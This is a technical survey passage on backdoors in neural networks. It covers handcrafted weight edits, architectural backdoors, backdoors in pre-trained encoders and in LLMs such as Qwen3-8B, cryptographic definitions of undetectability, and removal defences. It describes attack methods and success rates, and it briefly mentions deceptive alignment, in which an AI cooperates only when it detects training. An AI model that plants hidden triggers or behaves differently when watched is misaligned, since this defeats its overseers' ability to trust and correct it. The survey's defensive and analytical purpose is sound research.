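If training is exactly repeatable, a defender with both the data and the model can run it again and compare the parameters. Any edit will show up as a difference. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin recommended a related safeguard in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which is to have an outside trainer prove cryptographically that it followed the prescribed procedure. They note that this is difficult at present, partly because training on fast hardware is not exactly repeatable. Such a proof would also not show that the data were clean.

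### Which impossibility results carry over

Pichler and colleagues proved their impossibility theorem for detectors that see the training data, then used the ordering to extend it to detectors that see only the model. Without the ordering, the proof covers only detectors that see the training data.

Universal detection from the model alone is still impossible against attackers who can replace all the parameters, because they can hand over a model that they trained normally on poisoned data. This argument does not cover attackers who can make only restricted edits, or defenders who can repeat the training on the original data.

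The theorem also does not imply that any particular backdoor is undetectable. Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop arbitrary backdoors, but that for any single backdoored network, some defence can detect it. The second claim is trivially true, since a detector could recognise that network's exact parameters, but a useful detector has to work on networks its designer has never seen.

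The impossibility claim of Khaddaj and colleagues also concerns features of the training data. If an attacker edits the weights of a model trained on clean data, the data contain no planted feature to find, so the claim does not apply. A defender who tests only the model's behaviour may still confuse the edited backdoor with a natural trigger, such as the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues describe.

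### What survives in input space

However a backdoor is installed, the finished network is a function, and we can still describe the inputs on which it misbehaves. The trigger set T, the trigger condition V and the two error rates ε₁ and ε₀ therefore keep their meaning. *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces the attacker's outputs if and only if a trigger is present. This definition does not mention training data, which suits the paper's attack because it changes the structure of a finished model and requires no poisoning.

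The conflict between the attacker's two goals survives too. Let P be the distribution of clean inputs from the non-target classes, and Q the distribution of the same inputs with the trigger added. By the definition of total variation distance, every classifier f satisfies

Pr_Q[ f(x) = t ] ≤ Pr_P[ f(x) = t ] + TV(P, Q)

The left side is the attack success rate. The first term on the right is the share of clean non-target inputs that f assigns to the target class. In the earlier Gaussian example, a trigger of length 1 gives a TV distance of 0.38. If f may mislabel at most 5% of clean class-1 inputs, no backdoor with this trigger can succeed on more than 43% of class-1 inputs, whether the attacker poisons data or edits weights. For a trigger of length 4, the distance is 0.95, so the bound hardly restricts the attacker.

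Part of Manoj and Blum's theory also applies to backdoors placed directly in a model, because memorization capacity depends on which functions a set 𝓗 contains, not on how a learner chooses among them. An attacker cannot overcome a capacity of zero by editing the weights, but can by changing the architecture, because that changes 𝓗.

The rest of the mixture theory, which concerns how the network came to be backdoored, no longer applies. The best predictor f_1 equals the clean predictor f_0, so the theory predicts no backdoor. We could invent a mixture that would have produced the same network, but γ would have no definite value. In the three-dimensional example, any γ above zero gives the attacker's label at the triggered points.

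The bounds on sample size do not apply to these attacks, because they are stated in terms of the number of poisoned examples and these attacks use none. Kaneko's lemma does not apply either, because it requires that information about V reach the model only through labels. An attacker who edits the parameters can write V into them directly, so V need not be learnable from examples.

### Edits to trained weights

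An attacker creates a weight-level backdoor by changing a model's trained parameters directly. Hong and colleagues did this by hand to trained image classifiers, without retraining them or altering their architecture. They tested four datasets and four network designs. The attack success rate was at least 96% in the main tests, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most about three percentage points.

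The attacks needed only 50 to 250 images to plan the edits, and these images did not have to come from the training set. On CIFAR-10, 50 images were enough for a 100% success rate, while ordinary poisoning needed at least 1,000 poisoned training examples for comparable success. The two counts measure different things because the editor's images are not poisons, which is also why a bound on the number of poisoned examples cannot limit an editor.

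Hong and colleagues also report that their edited networks had no triggers beyond the intended one. The poisoned classifiers of Qiao and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, responded to many patches that nobody had planted. In another test, the curvature of the loss revealed poisoned networks but not edited ones. A detector calibrated on poisoned models may therefore miss edited ones.

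Their result on Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for a small patch producing the target label, is less informative about weight editing. It caught only 10% of edited MNIST classifiers when the trigger was larger than 12×12 pixels, but it is designed to find small triggers, and a poisoner can also choose a large one.

Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, asked how small a change to the weights can insert a backdoor. They allowed each weight to move by at most a fixed amount from its original value. The table shows results for three CIFAR-10 classifiers of different depths. Attack success includes images that already belong to the target class, so guessing scores about 10%.

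| Network | Original clean accuracy | Largest change per weight | Clean accuracy afterwards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.5% | 0.002 | 86.8% | 18.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 91.5% | 0.005 | 87.3% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 0.002 | 88.3% | 36.8% |
| ResNet-32 | 92.3% | 0.005 | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.3% | 0.002 | 89.3% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-56 | 93.3% | 0.005 | 92.0% | 99.9% |

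With the tightest limit, the backdoors lowered clean accuracy by about four percentage points or more. For ResNet-56 at the 0.005 limit, the small changes to individual weights together amounted to 5.7% of the length of the original weight vector.

In this hybrid attack, the original network learned from clean data, but Garg and colleagues computed the weight changes by training it further on a private set with one triggered copy of every clean example. The private set is a mixture with γ = ½, but the original training set has γ = 0, so somebody who audits the publisher's dataset will find nothing wrong. Even the private mixture does not explain the variation in results, because it is the same in every row of the table while attack success ranges from 18% to nearly 100%. Success varies with the limit on the weight changes and the network being changed, which the mixture model leaves out.

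A defender with a trusted copy of the original weights could find such an edit by comparing the two. Without a copy, the defender may mistake the edit for rounding error. Garg and colleagues point out that storing weights at lower precision also changes them slightly.

### Backdoors that survive retraining

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tests backdoors in the architecture, which survive honest retraining on clean data. In the notation above, the coin J now selects the training algorithm, and the parameters are θ = A_J(D). The data are independent of J, so a test that uses only the data still has an error of one half. But training a new copy no longer gives a clean model if the defender uses the supplied architecture.

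The researchers compared their attack with BadNets and with their own version of handcrafted weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 models per attack and kept the best one. In a separate test, they took models backdoored on CIFAR-10, reset all the weights, and retrained the models on photographs of faces.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger | Backdoor after retraining on faces |
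|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | None |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | Gone |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | Gone |
| Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% | Still works |

With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is chance level. In a model retrained on faces, the architectural backdoor again reduced accuracy to chance level when the trigger was present. The clean distribution P_0 and the labels had changed completely since the attacker designed the backdoor, but the trigger condition was still a small checkerboard in the corner of the image. No fixed pair of P_0 and P_b describes a backdoor that works in both cases.

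The attack has no target label either, because the attacker cannot know what weights the user's training will produce and so cannot choose which wrong label the trigger will cause. The attack counts as successful if accuracy collapses.

The evidence on whether handcrafted weights survive fine-tuning is mixed. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned their edited networks for five epochs (full passes through the data), and the attack success rate fell by at most about 11%. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that a handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch. Hong and colleagues kept the same task and designed their edits to resist fine-tuning, whereas Bober-Irizar and colleagues switched from German to Belgian traffic signs. Their version of the handcrafted attack was also weaker from the start, as the table shows.

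Defenders can inspect the architecture for a direct link between the input and a later part of the network. According to Bober-Irizar and colleagues, a backdoor that works with any weights needs such a link, because nobody can predict what the trained layers in between will do to the trigger. But they warn that people often struggle to inspect automatically designed architectures. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* adds that no mainstream benchmark marks the malicious parts of such networks in detail, which makes it hard to measure how completely a defence has repaired one.

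### A trigger with no target label

Many users start from a pre-trained network, an encoder that turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. They add a small classifier on top and fine-tune both parts for their own task. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who controls only the pre-training. This attacker makes the encoder f give every triggered input the same fixed representation v, and leaves clean representations almost unchanged:

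f(τ(x)) ≈ v for every input x

This is a neuron-level backdoor because it is defined by internal activations, not by an output label. When the attacker installs it, the user may not yet have decided whether to classify film reviews or spam. The trigger distribution P_b is a distribution of inputs with labels, and at this stage the labels are missing.

The attacker knows that all triggered inputs will get the same label, but not which one, because that is determined only when the user trains the classifier. Suppose each representation has two coordinates, and the second is zero for all clean inputs. The classifier computes the score a·z₁ + b·z₂ and labels an input positive if the score is above zero. Clean data determine the sign of a but give no information about b, which therefore keeps its random starting value. If every triggered input has the representation v = (0, 5), its score is 5b,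 so all triggered inputs are labeled positive if b = 0.1 and negative if b = −0.1.

When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the same backdoored language model with different random seeds, the target label of a given trigger changed. To measure attack success, they gave the fine-tuned model the trigger alone and recorded the predicted label, then counted how often the trigger moved inputs from the other class to that label.

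Zhang and colleagues tested two language models and two image models on three tasks each. The attack success rate was between 91.9% and 100%, and clean performance stayed within half a percentage point of the unattacked models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they are the best results for each label across triggers and seeds. All six tasks had only two classes, so the six triggers could easily cover both labels. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is harder to use when there are more classes than triggers.

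We could partly repair the mixture model by treating v as the label of triggered inputs during pre-training. That would describe how the encoder learns the representation, but not which class triggered inputs will end up in. After fine-tuning, we can fill in that class as the label and write down a complete P_b. But the label depends on the user's clean training data and random seed, so the attacker didn't choose it.

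### Do poisoned and edited backdoors look alike inside?

If poisoning and weight editing produced the same internal changes, a detector developed on poisoned models might also catch edited ones. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, June 2026) reported evidence that many backdoors in language models share internal structure.

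Researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They gave a clean model and a backdoored one the same prompts containing the trigger, and recorded the ten features whose activity differed most. They did this for three backdoors fine-tuned into Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists.

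Mahmoud and colleagues then tested these five features on four other backdoors. Two of the backdoors made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text. One was installed by fine-tuning and the other by editing the weights directly, so this pair is the closest the experiment comes to comparing installation channels.

| Test on the sentiment backdoor | Installed by fine-tuning | Installed by weight editing |
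|---|---|---|
| Largest cut in attack success from suppressing one shared feature | 96% | 42% |
| Highest rate of the target behaviour on clean prompts after amplifying one shared feature | 91% | 30% |
| AUROC of the best single feature for spotting triggered prompts | 0.846 | 0.523 |

The 42% cut suggests some overlap between the two channels. For detection, however, an AUROC of 0.523 is barely better than guessing, and two classifiers that combined several features scored the same. According to the abstract, the features generalise to weight-editing attacks, but according to the limitations section, they transfer less well to weight-edited backdoors. The study tested only one edited backdoor in one model, so it cannot show whether this weakness is typical. It did not test architectural backdoors.

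The amplification results are also weaker evidence than the suppression results, because amplifying a direction can produce the target behaviour even if the trigger doesn't work through that direction. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a general direction that separates aligned from misaligned answers. Amplifying it produced the target behaviour on every clean prompt for both sentiment backdoors, but suppressing it reduced attack success by only 3.8% and 1.0%.

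They also propose a defence that suppresses the shared features during fine-tuning. In Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor that elicits harmful answers from 95% to 3%. The defender must control the fine-tuning, so the defence cannot stop someone who edits the weights afterwards.

How a backdoor is installed does not fully explain whether it shares the five features. Mahmoud and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples that linked the year 2027 with content about Israel. The model then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Although the model had learned this backdoor from data, the five features hardly responded to it and did not reliably suppress it. The two features that controlled it were specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

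## Which formal definitions cover attackers who choose the function or the weights?

A threat model for a downloaded network has to start from the finished model, because the training data may contain no trace of the attack. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton et al., 2024) treats the model as a function and studies whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives as an input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (Goldwasser, Kim et al.) compares the models that a dishonest trainer might deliver with those that an honest one might.

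### A game with a random trigger

The game of Christiano and colleagues concerns functions that give each input of n bits one of two labels. All the functions come from a known class 𝓕, such as the decision trees below a certain size. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses an input distribution D and an original function f in 𝓕.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
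3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* in 𝓕. It must give x* a different label than f does, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts the input or rejects it as a trigger.

The defender can read the whole function and draw inputs from D, but the labels for these inputs come from the function received, which may be f*. The class 𝓕 is ε-defendable with confidence 1−δ if some defender strategy makes the right decision with probability at least 1−δ against every attacker.

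The game has no training step, so the attacker may obtain f* by poisoning data, by editing weights as Hong and colleagues did, or in any other way, as long as f* belongs to 𝓕. The defender judges one input rather than the whole model because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that some backdoored models are undetectable without a particular input to examine.

### Why chance picks the trigger

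If f and f* disagree on a single input, each is equally a backdoored version of the other, and nothing in the two functions shows which came first. A random trigger x* breaks this symmetry. The attacker chose f without knowing x*, so x* is a typical input for f, but the attacker built f* to misbehave on x*.

The attacker must also choose f before x* is drawn. Christiano and colleagues show why with a class of functions that each single out one input. In our four-pixel example, the class has 16 functions, each labeling one black-and-white image "bright" and the other 15 "dark". An attacker who saw x* first could choose an f whose only bright image is x*, and an f* whose only bright image is another image picked at random. These functions disagree on two of the 16 images, so the attack is allowed for ε = 1/8. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would see a function with one random bright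 image and an unrelated input, so it could do no better than guess.

In the actual game, f's bright image is fixed before x* is drawn at random. Unless x* is that image, f labels x* "dark", and the only function in the class that labels x* "bright" is the one whose bright image is x*. A defender who rejects every input labelled "bright" therefore wins 15 times out of 16.

The random trigger also limits what the game covers. Gu and colleagues chose their trigger, a yellow square, and signs that carry it almost never occur in clean data. An attacker in the game could include such signs in D but could not choose which input becomes the trigger, so a guarantee in this game is not a guarantee against BadNets.

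### Defence without computational limits

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(VC(𝓕)·ε) )

Here VC(𝓕) is the VC dimension, and Θ means the formula is correct up to a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC(𝓕), which Christiano and colleagues write as ε = o(1/VC(𝓕)).

An attacker can reach this limit by choosing d = VC(𝓕) inputs that the functions in 𝓕 can label in every possible way, and making D uniform over them. The attacker picks a random labelling as f and changes only the label of x*, so the two functions differ on 1/d of the inputs. Because every labelling was equally likely, the correct label of x* can't be inferred from the other d−1 labels.

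When ε is smaller, the defender can use a learning algorithm. The defender draws a small sample labelled by the received function, predicts the label of the suspicious input from that sample alone, and repeats this with many fresh samples. If most predictions differ from the function's label for that input, the defender rejects the input.

A larger sample gives better predictions but is more likely to include an input on which f* is wrong. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) examples, so each sample has at least a four-in-five chance of containing no such input. With a VC dimension of 10 and ε = 0.0001, each sample has about 2,000 examples, and a classical bound limits the prediction error to 10/2,001, or 0.5%. With enough repetitions, the defender then wins at least 98.5% of games.

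In this sense, defence is exactly as hard as learning when computing power is unlimited. The VC dimension also governs how many examples a learner needs, as in the bounds of Manoj and Blum. Large networks have an enormous VC dimension, which makes the condition on ε very strict. With a billion parameters, it requires the backdoored function to differ from the original on far fewer than one input in a billion. However, the threshold describes the worst attack in the class, and a typical attack may be easier to detect.

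### Defence in a reasonable amount of time

The prediction method behind this theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if, for some polynomial p, a strategy that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ reaches confidence 1−δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). The limit on ε is necessary because even a defender with unlimited computing time loses when ε is too large.

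Every class that an efficient algorithm can learn is efficiently defendable. The proof keeps the voting strategy and replaces the slow predictor with the efficient learner. The reverse is false, so defence is strictly easier than learning, but the proof of this uses a class in which no attack is possible. The class consists of random-looking functions that no efficient learner can predict. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so none is close enough to another to serve as its backdoored version. A second version of the class always gives the attacker a valid backdoor, which the defender can detect by checking whether the function treats the input as a special case.

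In both versions, the functions consult a "random oracle", an idealised source of random answers that every program can query. Without the oracle, the result still holds if evaluating the functions may take more than polynomial time. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that it also holds for functions that are quick to evaluate, assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

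Decision trees are a more natural example. To evaluate one, we test one bit of the input at a time, branching left or right, until we reach a leaf that holds the label. If inputs are uniformly random and no path tests the same bit twice, a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs reach any given leaf at depth k. The defender can therefore reject the suspicious input if it reaches an unusually deep leaf.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2^(−40). If the trigger reaches depth a in f and depth b in f*, then at least a 2^(−(a+b)) fraction of inputs reaches the same two leaves, and the functions disagree on all of them. So a + b must be at least 40, and one of these leaves must be at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches such a deep leaf of f with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in f*, and a defender who rejects inputs at depth 20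 or more wins at least 99.9% of games.

This defence evaluates the tree once and needs no labelled examples, so it is faster than any learning algorithm. It works by examining how the tree computes its answer, and Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. The theorem applies only to uniformly distributed inputs. Christiano and colleagues also give an example where a similar check on Boolean formulas can fail, because every step of the backdoored formula looks ordinary on random inputs.

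Efficient defence is impossible for sufficiently rich classes, such as polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Even when f* differs from f on only one of the 2^n inputs, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. A defender with unlimited computation would win almost every time, because the VC dimension of these circuits grows only polynomially while ε shrinks exponentially. The function's description therefore contains enough information to expose the trigger.

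Kaneko's dichotomy does not protect against this attacker, who writes the function directly and does not have to install it through labels. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates only when it finds signs that it is in training. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because in deceptive alignment no attacker has to cope with a random trigger, and the defender has the whole training record, which might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished function.

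### Comparing distributions of models

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor through the process that produces the model. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, restate the definition with three algorithms:

- Train produces an honest model h.
- Backdoor produces a backdoored model h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ to which h̃ gives a different label than it gives to x.

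Training involves random choices, so Train and Backdoor each define a probability distribution over models. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A has a negligible advantage, where

advantage = | Pr[ A(h̃) = 1 ] − Pr[ A(h) = 1 ] |

An advantage is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c as the size parameter n grows. In Pichler and colleagues' hidden-coin setup, a test with advantage a has an error of ½(1 − a), provided its answers are reversed if that lowers the error. An undetectable backdoor therefore keeps every efficient detector's error near one half.

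The defender knows the algorithm Backdoor, so a test can detect a backdoored model even if its weights look ordinary. For example, if Train draws a model's only weight from the standard normal distribution and Backdoor always sets it to 0.37, a test for exactly 0.37 has an advantage of 1. Backdoor therefore needs secret random choices, and the distribution of its models must be nearly indistinguishable from that of honest models to any efficient test.

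Black-box undetectability applies to tests that can only query the model and see its outputs. White-box undetectability applies to tests that also receive the weights, architecture and training data. The white-box guarantee is stronger because a test that has the weights and architecture can also run the model.

The black-box result holds for every training procedure if secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that only the holder of a private key can create. No efficient defender can then find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. These backdoors are also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make a new one. Bogdanov and colleagues note that black-box undetectability alone requires only one-way functions.

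The white-box results rely on assumptions about random data and apply to two kinds of model. One is random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through a fixed layer of random cosine functions and trains only a linear classifier on top. For this model, the backdoor is undetectable if the Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) problem is hard. CLWE is the problem of distinguishing samples from a normal distribution from samples that bunch into thin layers along a secret direction. Cryptographers have shown that solving it efficiently would also solve lattice problems that they believe to be hard.

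The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of random weights. The result for this network relies on sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether normally distributed vectors vary slightly more along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes this second result as preliminary.

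### Choosing a clean reference

The random Fourier features method specifies how to draw its random weights, which gives it an honest distribution. A pretrained image classifier has no such specified distribution, because its publisher releases one set of weights and nobody can write down the probability that honest training would have produced them.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) proposed a different standard of comparison. In the paper, a classifier is functionally clean if it performs its intended task and does not respond to a trigger that an attacker planted. The definition depends only on behaviour, so any classifier that labels every input the same way as a clean one is also clean. A clean-reference distribution is any probability distribution over functionally clean classifiers, and it need not resemble anything that honest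 training produces.

In the game that defines undetectability, a challenger draws a classifier from a given distribution, tosses a fair coin, and gives the defender either that classifier or a backdoored version of it. The defender can read all the weights and knows the attack algorithm and the distribution of clean inputs, but not the attacker's random choices, the trigger or the target label. The attack is undetectable if every efficient defender's advantage in telling the two cases apart tends to zero as the network's layers get wider.

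Choudhary and colleagues compare backdoored networks with honest networks that have a small amount of random noise added to some of their weights. They prove that telling the two apart is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The result covers convolutional networks and vision transformers, which are much closer than random Fourier features to the networks people use. It holds even if the defender knows the original weights, because the defender could see that the weights had changed but could not efficiently tell whether the change was only noise.

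What "undetectable" means depends on the reference model we compare the backdoored model with. Suppose the honest version of our one-weight model always has the weight 0.37, and the backdoored version has 0.37 plus a little noise. If the reference is the honest model, a test that flags every weight other than 0.37 distinguishes the two perfectly. If the reference is also 0.37 plus noise, the same test has no advantage, because it flags the reference models just as often.

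Choudhary and colleagues argue that their choice does not weaken the guarantee, because a sound detector must accept every clean model, including the noisy ones, and so cannot rely on the noise. This holds for detectors that examine only a model's behaviour. But a platform that screens downloads might choose to reject every model whose weights differ from a trusted original, because this would seldom block a model its users need.

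Bogdanov and colleagues raise a similar concern about a 2024 extension of the white-box result to broader networks and language models. That extension uses indistinguishability obfuscation, and even its honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. So under this definition, finding such a circuit in a downloaded model does not count as detecting a backdoor, though it would give a defender good reason not to use the model.

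The noisy networks may also not be perfectly clean. The paper claims in places that the noisy networks match the originals on every input, but the proof covers only inputs for which the original's top score is clearly ahead of the others. In the experiments, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs. The attacker's trigger worked about as often on the noisy networks as on the originals, which suggests that the disagreements are not backdoors.

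The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures, because an advantage that only tends to zero may do so very slowly. For example, an advantage of 1/ln d, where d is the width of a layer, would still be 0.16 at a width of 512. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption does not support a negligible advantage, because algorithms faster than exhaustive search exist for sparse PCA.

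Three published detectors, tested on nine combinations of network and dataset, had an average advantage of 0.12, close to guessing. Measuring accuracy would apparently have worked much better in some cases. On CIFAR-10, the noisy ResNet-18 networks had an average accuracy of 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across ten runs. The backdoored ones averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a defender who flags every network below 85% has an advantage of about 0.94.

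This is consistent with the theorem, which describes the limit of very wide layers, but it shows that networks of this size can be far from that limit. The vision transformer on CIFAR-10 lost only 0.2 points, so the same test would be much less useful there. The test also requires the original network's accuracy, which a user who has seen only the backdoored version cannot know.

### Backdoors as an advantage in finding collisions

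Goldwasser and colleagues require that the key let its holder change the model's output, but they do not analyse whether an outsider could do so without it. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, an outsider can do better than the key holder in the CLWE-based result. Their own definition, published in July 2026, therefore measures how much power the key adds.

They consider models that turn an input into a list of numbers. A collision is a pair of different inputs with almost the same output. A face-recognition system with a collision might treat photographs of two people as the same person. Their definition also has an honest generator, which produces a model F, a dishonest generator, which produces a model F̂ and a key, and an activation algorithm. It has three requirements:

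1. The total variation distance between the distributions of F and F̂, including all their weights, tends to zero.
2. For every input x, the key holder can compute a different input x′, with entries of similar size, such that the outputs F̂(x) and F̂(x′) are at most δ0 apart.
3. Without the key, no efficient algorithm that can read F̂ finds any two different inputs with outputs at most δ1 apart, except with negligible probability.

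The strength of the backdoor is δ1/δ0, and the backdoor counts as meaningful only if this ratio is greater than 1. For example, if the key holder can bring outputs within 0.001 of each other and nobody else can bring them within 0.1, the strength is 100. There is no target label, and adversarial examples of this kind are the reverse of the usual ones, since a large change in the input produces an unusually small change in the output.

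The first requirement is statistical, so it holds even against defenders with unlimited computing power, while the third holds only against efficient algorithms. Anyone with unlimited computing power could find the collisions by searching all the inputs, but this would not prove dishonesty, because honest models of this kind contain such collisions too. The backdoored model hardly differs from an honest one, and it counts as backdoored because its trainer knows where to find the collisions. A definition based only on a model's behaviour, or only on its weights, cannot capture this.

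Bogdanov and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist, under standard assumptions about lattice problems, for deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of normally distributed random numbers, which compresses n input values to a smaller number m.
- In the remaining layers, small changes cannot become very large, and large changes cannot become very small.
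- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The strength grows exponentially with the compression ratio n/m. The training data and later training steps are the same as in honest training, so the poisoning rate is zero and the mixture model does not capture the attack.

The distance between the two distributions is of the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants too, n = 20m gives a distance of about 0.22, and a distance of 0.01 requires n = 10,000m. The distance cannot be much smaller than this, because Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an efficient test with an advantage of the same order. "Statistically undetectable" is therefore a stronger claim than that of Goldwasser and colleagues in the computing power it allows the defender, but a weaker one in the advantage it allows, since a defender may still do somewhat better than guessing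 at moderate compression.

The same result has a benign use. The trainer can reveal the key to prove that they trained the model, much as Adi and colleagues used secret images as a watermark. Anyone can check the proof by running the model on two inputs.

### Restricted models and an implementation

These white-box theorems do not cover arbitrary networks. Goldwasser and colleagues prove theirs for models with a single layer of random features, and Bogdanov and colleagues require a frozen random first layer. Choudhary and colleagues cover more common architectures, but only with a reference distribution they designed. Hong and colleagues successfully edited ordinary trained networks, but did not prove that other detectors would fail.

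In September 2026, Collins and colleagues tested whether the result for random Fourier features works in practice, using ordinary scientific software. With 64-dimensional inputs, their backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean model was 68.4% accurate. The real key changed 86.9% of the backdoored model's predictions, and a different parameter setting raised this to at least 99.8%.

A random fake key changed 48.9% of predictions. Collins and colleagues regard this as evidence that the backdoor responds only to the real key. At that rate, an outsider who tries random keys can also expect to change a given prediction after about two attempts, which is consistent with the complaint that the key in this scheme adds little power.

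They compared the backdoored and clean models with six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the models' behaviour, and none found a significant difference. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, they also compared two clean models and again found no difference. But two clean models come from the same distribution, so a good test should find no difference between them. This comparison shows that the tests don't raise false alarms, but it doesn't show that they can detect a backdoor. A better check would be to run the tests on a backdoor known to be detectable.

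The experiment also provides little evidence about the hardness assumption, because the inputs had at most 128 dimensions and Collins and colleagues warn that they have no evidence the problem is cryptographically hard at that size. They did not test detectors that adapt their queries to earlier answers or check whether the backdoor survives further training.

They also point out that undetectability applies to the model and not to records of its use. In this scheme, the attacker shifts every input by the same secret amount, so a defender who keeps logs might notice the shift recurring across unrelated inputs, even though the weights reveal nothing.

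### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to get correct answers from it. For example, suppose a model should report whether a four-pixel image has an odd or even number of white pixels, and an attacker has reversed its answer for one image. To classify an image x, the defender picks a random image r and creates a third image by inverting the pixels of x that are white in r. The image x has an odd number of white pixels exactly when one of the other two images has an odd number and the other has an even number.

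The defender can therefore work out the answer for x from the model's answers for the other two images. The result is wrong only if exactly one of those two is the attacker's image, which happens for two of the 16 choices of r. One attempt is therefore wrong with probability 1/8, and a majority vote over three attempts is wrong with probability about 4%. The defender gets the right answer without learning whether the model had a backdoor.

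The method works because the correct function is linear in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues develop the theory of such defences in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the defender can only query the suspect model and must produce labels that are accurate on average. Efficient defences exist for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. For Fourier-heavy functions, which consist largely of a few strong periodic components, the defender can even construct an entire clean model.

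Neither result covers neural networks in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* gives another defence of this type, which turns a backdoored model into a clean one if the model satisfies a smoothness condition. It resembles the certified defences that add noise to the input and take a vote over the model's predictions. Collins and colleagues did not test this defence on their implementation.

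These defences are consistent with the undetectability theorems, which rule out an efficient way to tell which algorithm produced a model. A defender who only wants correct labels does not need to know that. Choudhary and colleagues also recommend research on removing backdoors, but a simple removal method was unreliable in their experiments. After 20 passes of fine-tuning on 1% of the training data, the success rate of a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier fell from 60.8% to 21.9%. On CIFAR-10, two of the three networks still gave the attacker's label to at least 99% of triggered images.

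### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Attacker's choice | Defender's access | Objects compared | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | An input distribution and a function f, then a backdoored f* after chance draws the trigger | The function's full description, examples labelled by it, and one input | f with a random input, and f* with the trigger | Defence works without computational limits if and only if ε is far below 1/VC(𝓕); it is efficient for efficiently learnable classes and, under cryptographic assumptions, impossible for polynomial-size circuits |
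| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, black-box | The training algorithm and a secret key | Queries only | Distributions of honest and backdoored models | Undetectable backdoors exist for every training procedure, given secure signatures |
| Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, white-box | The training algorithm and a secret key | Weights, architecture and training data | Distributions of honest and backdoored models | Undetectable backdoors exist for random Fourier features (CLWE) and certain one-hidden-layer networks (sparse PCA) |
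| Choudhary and colleagues | Changes to a trained network's weights | All weights and the distribution of clean inputs | Backdoored networks and a clean-reference distribution | Every efficient defender's advantage tends to zero, if sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | How to generate the model, and a secret key | All weights, with unlimited computing power for detection but not for finding collisions | Distributions of honest and backdoored models, and the collisions that people with and without the key can find | The distributions' distance tends to zero, and the key gives access to much stronger collisions, if lattice problems are hard |
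| Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues | A possibly backdoored model | Queries only | The defender's labels and the correct ones | Efficient removal without detection for almost-linear and almost-polynomial functions |
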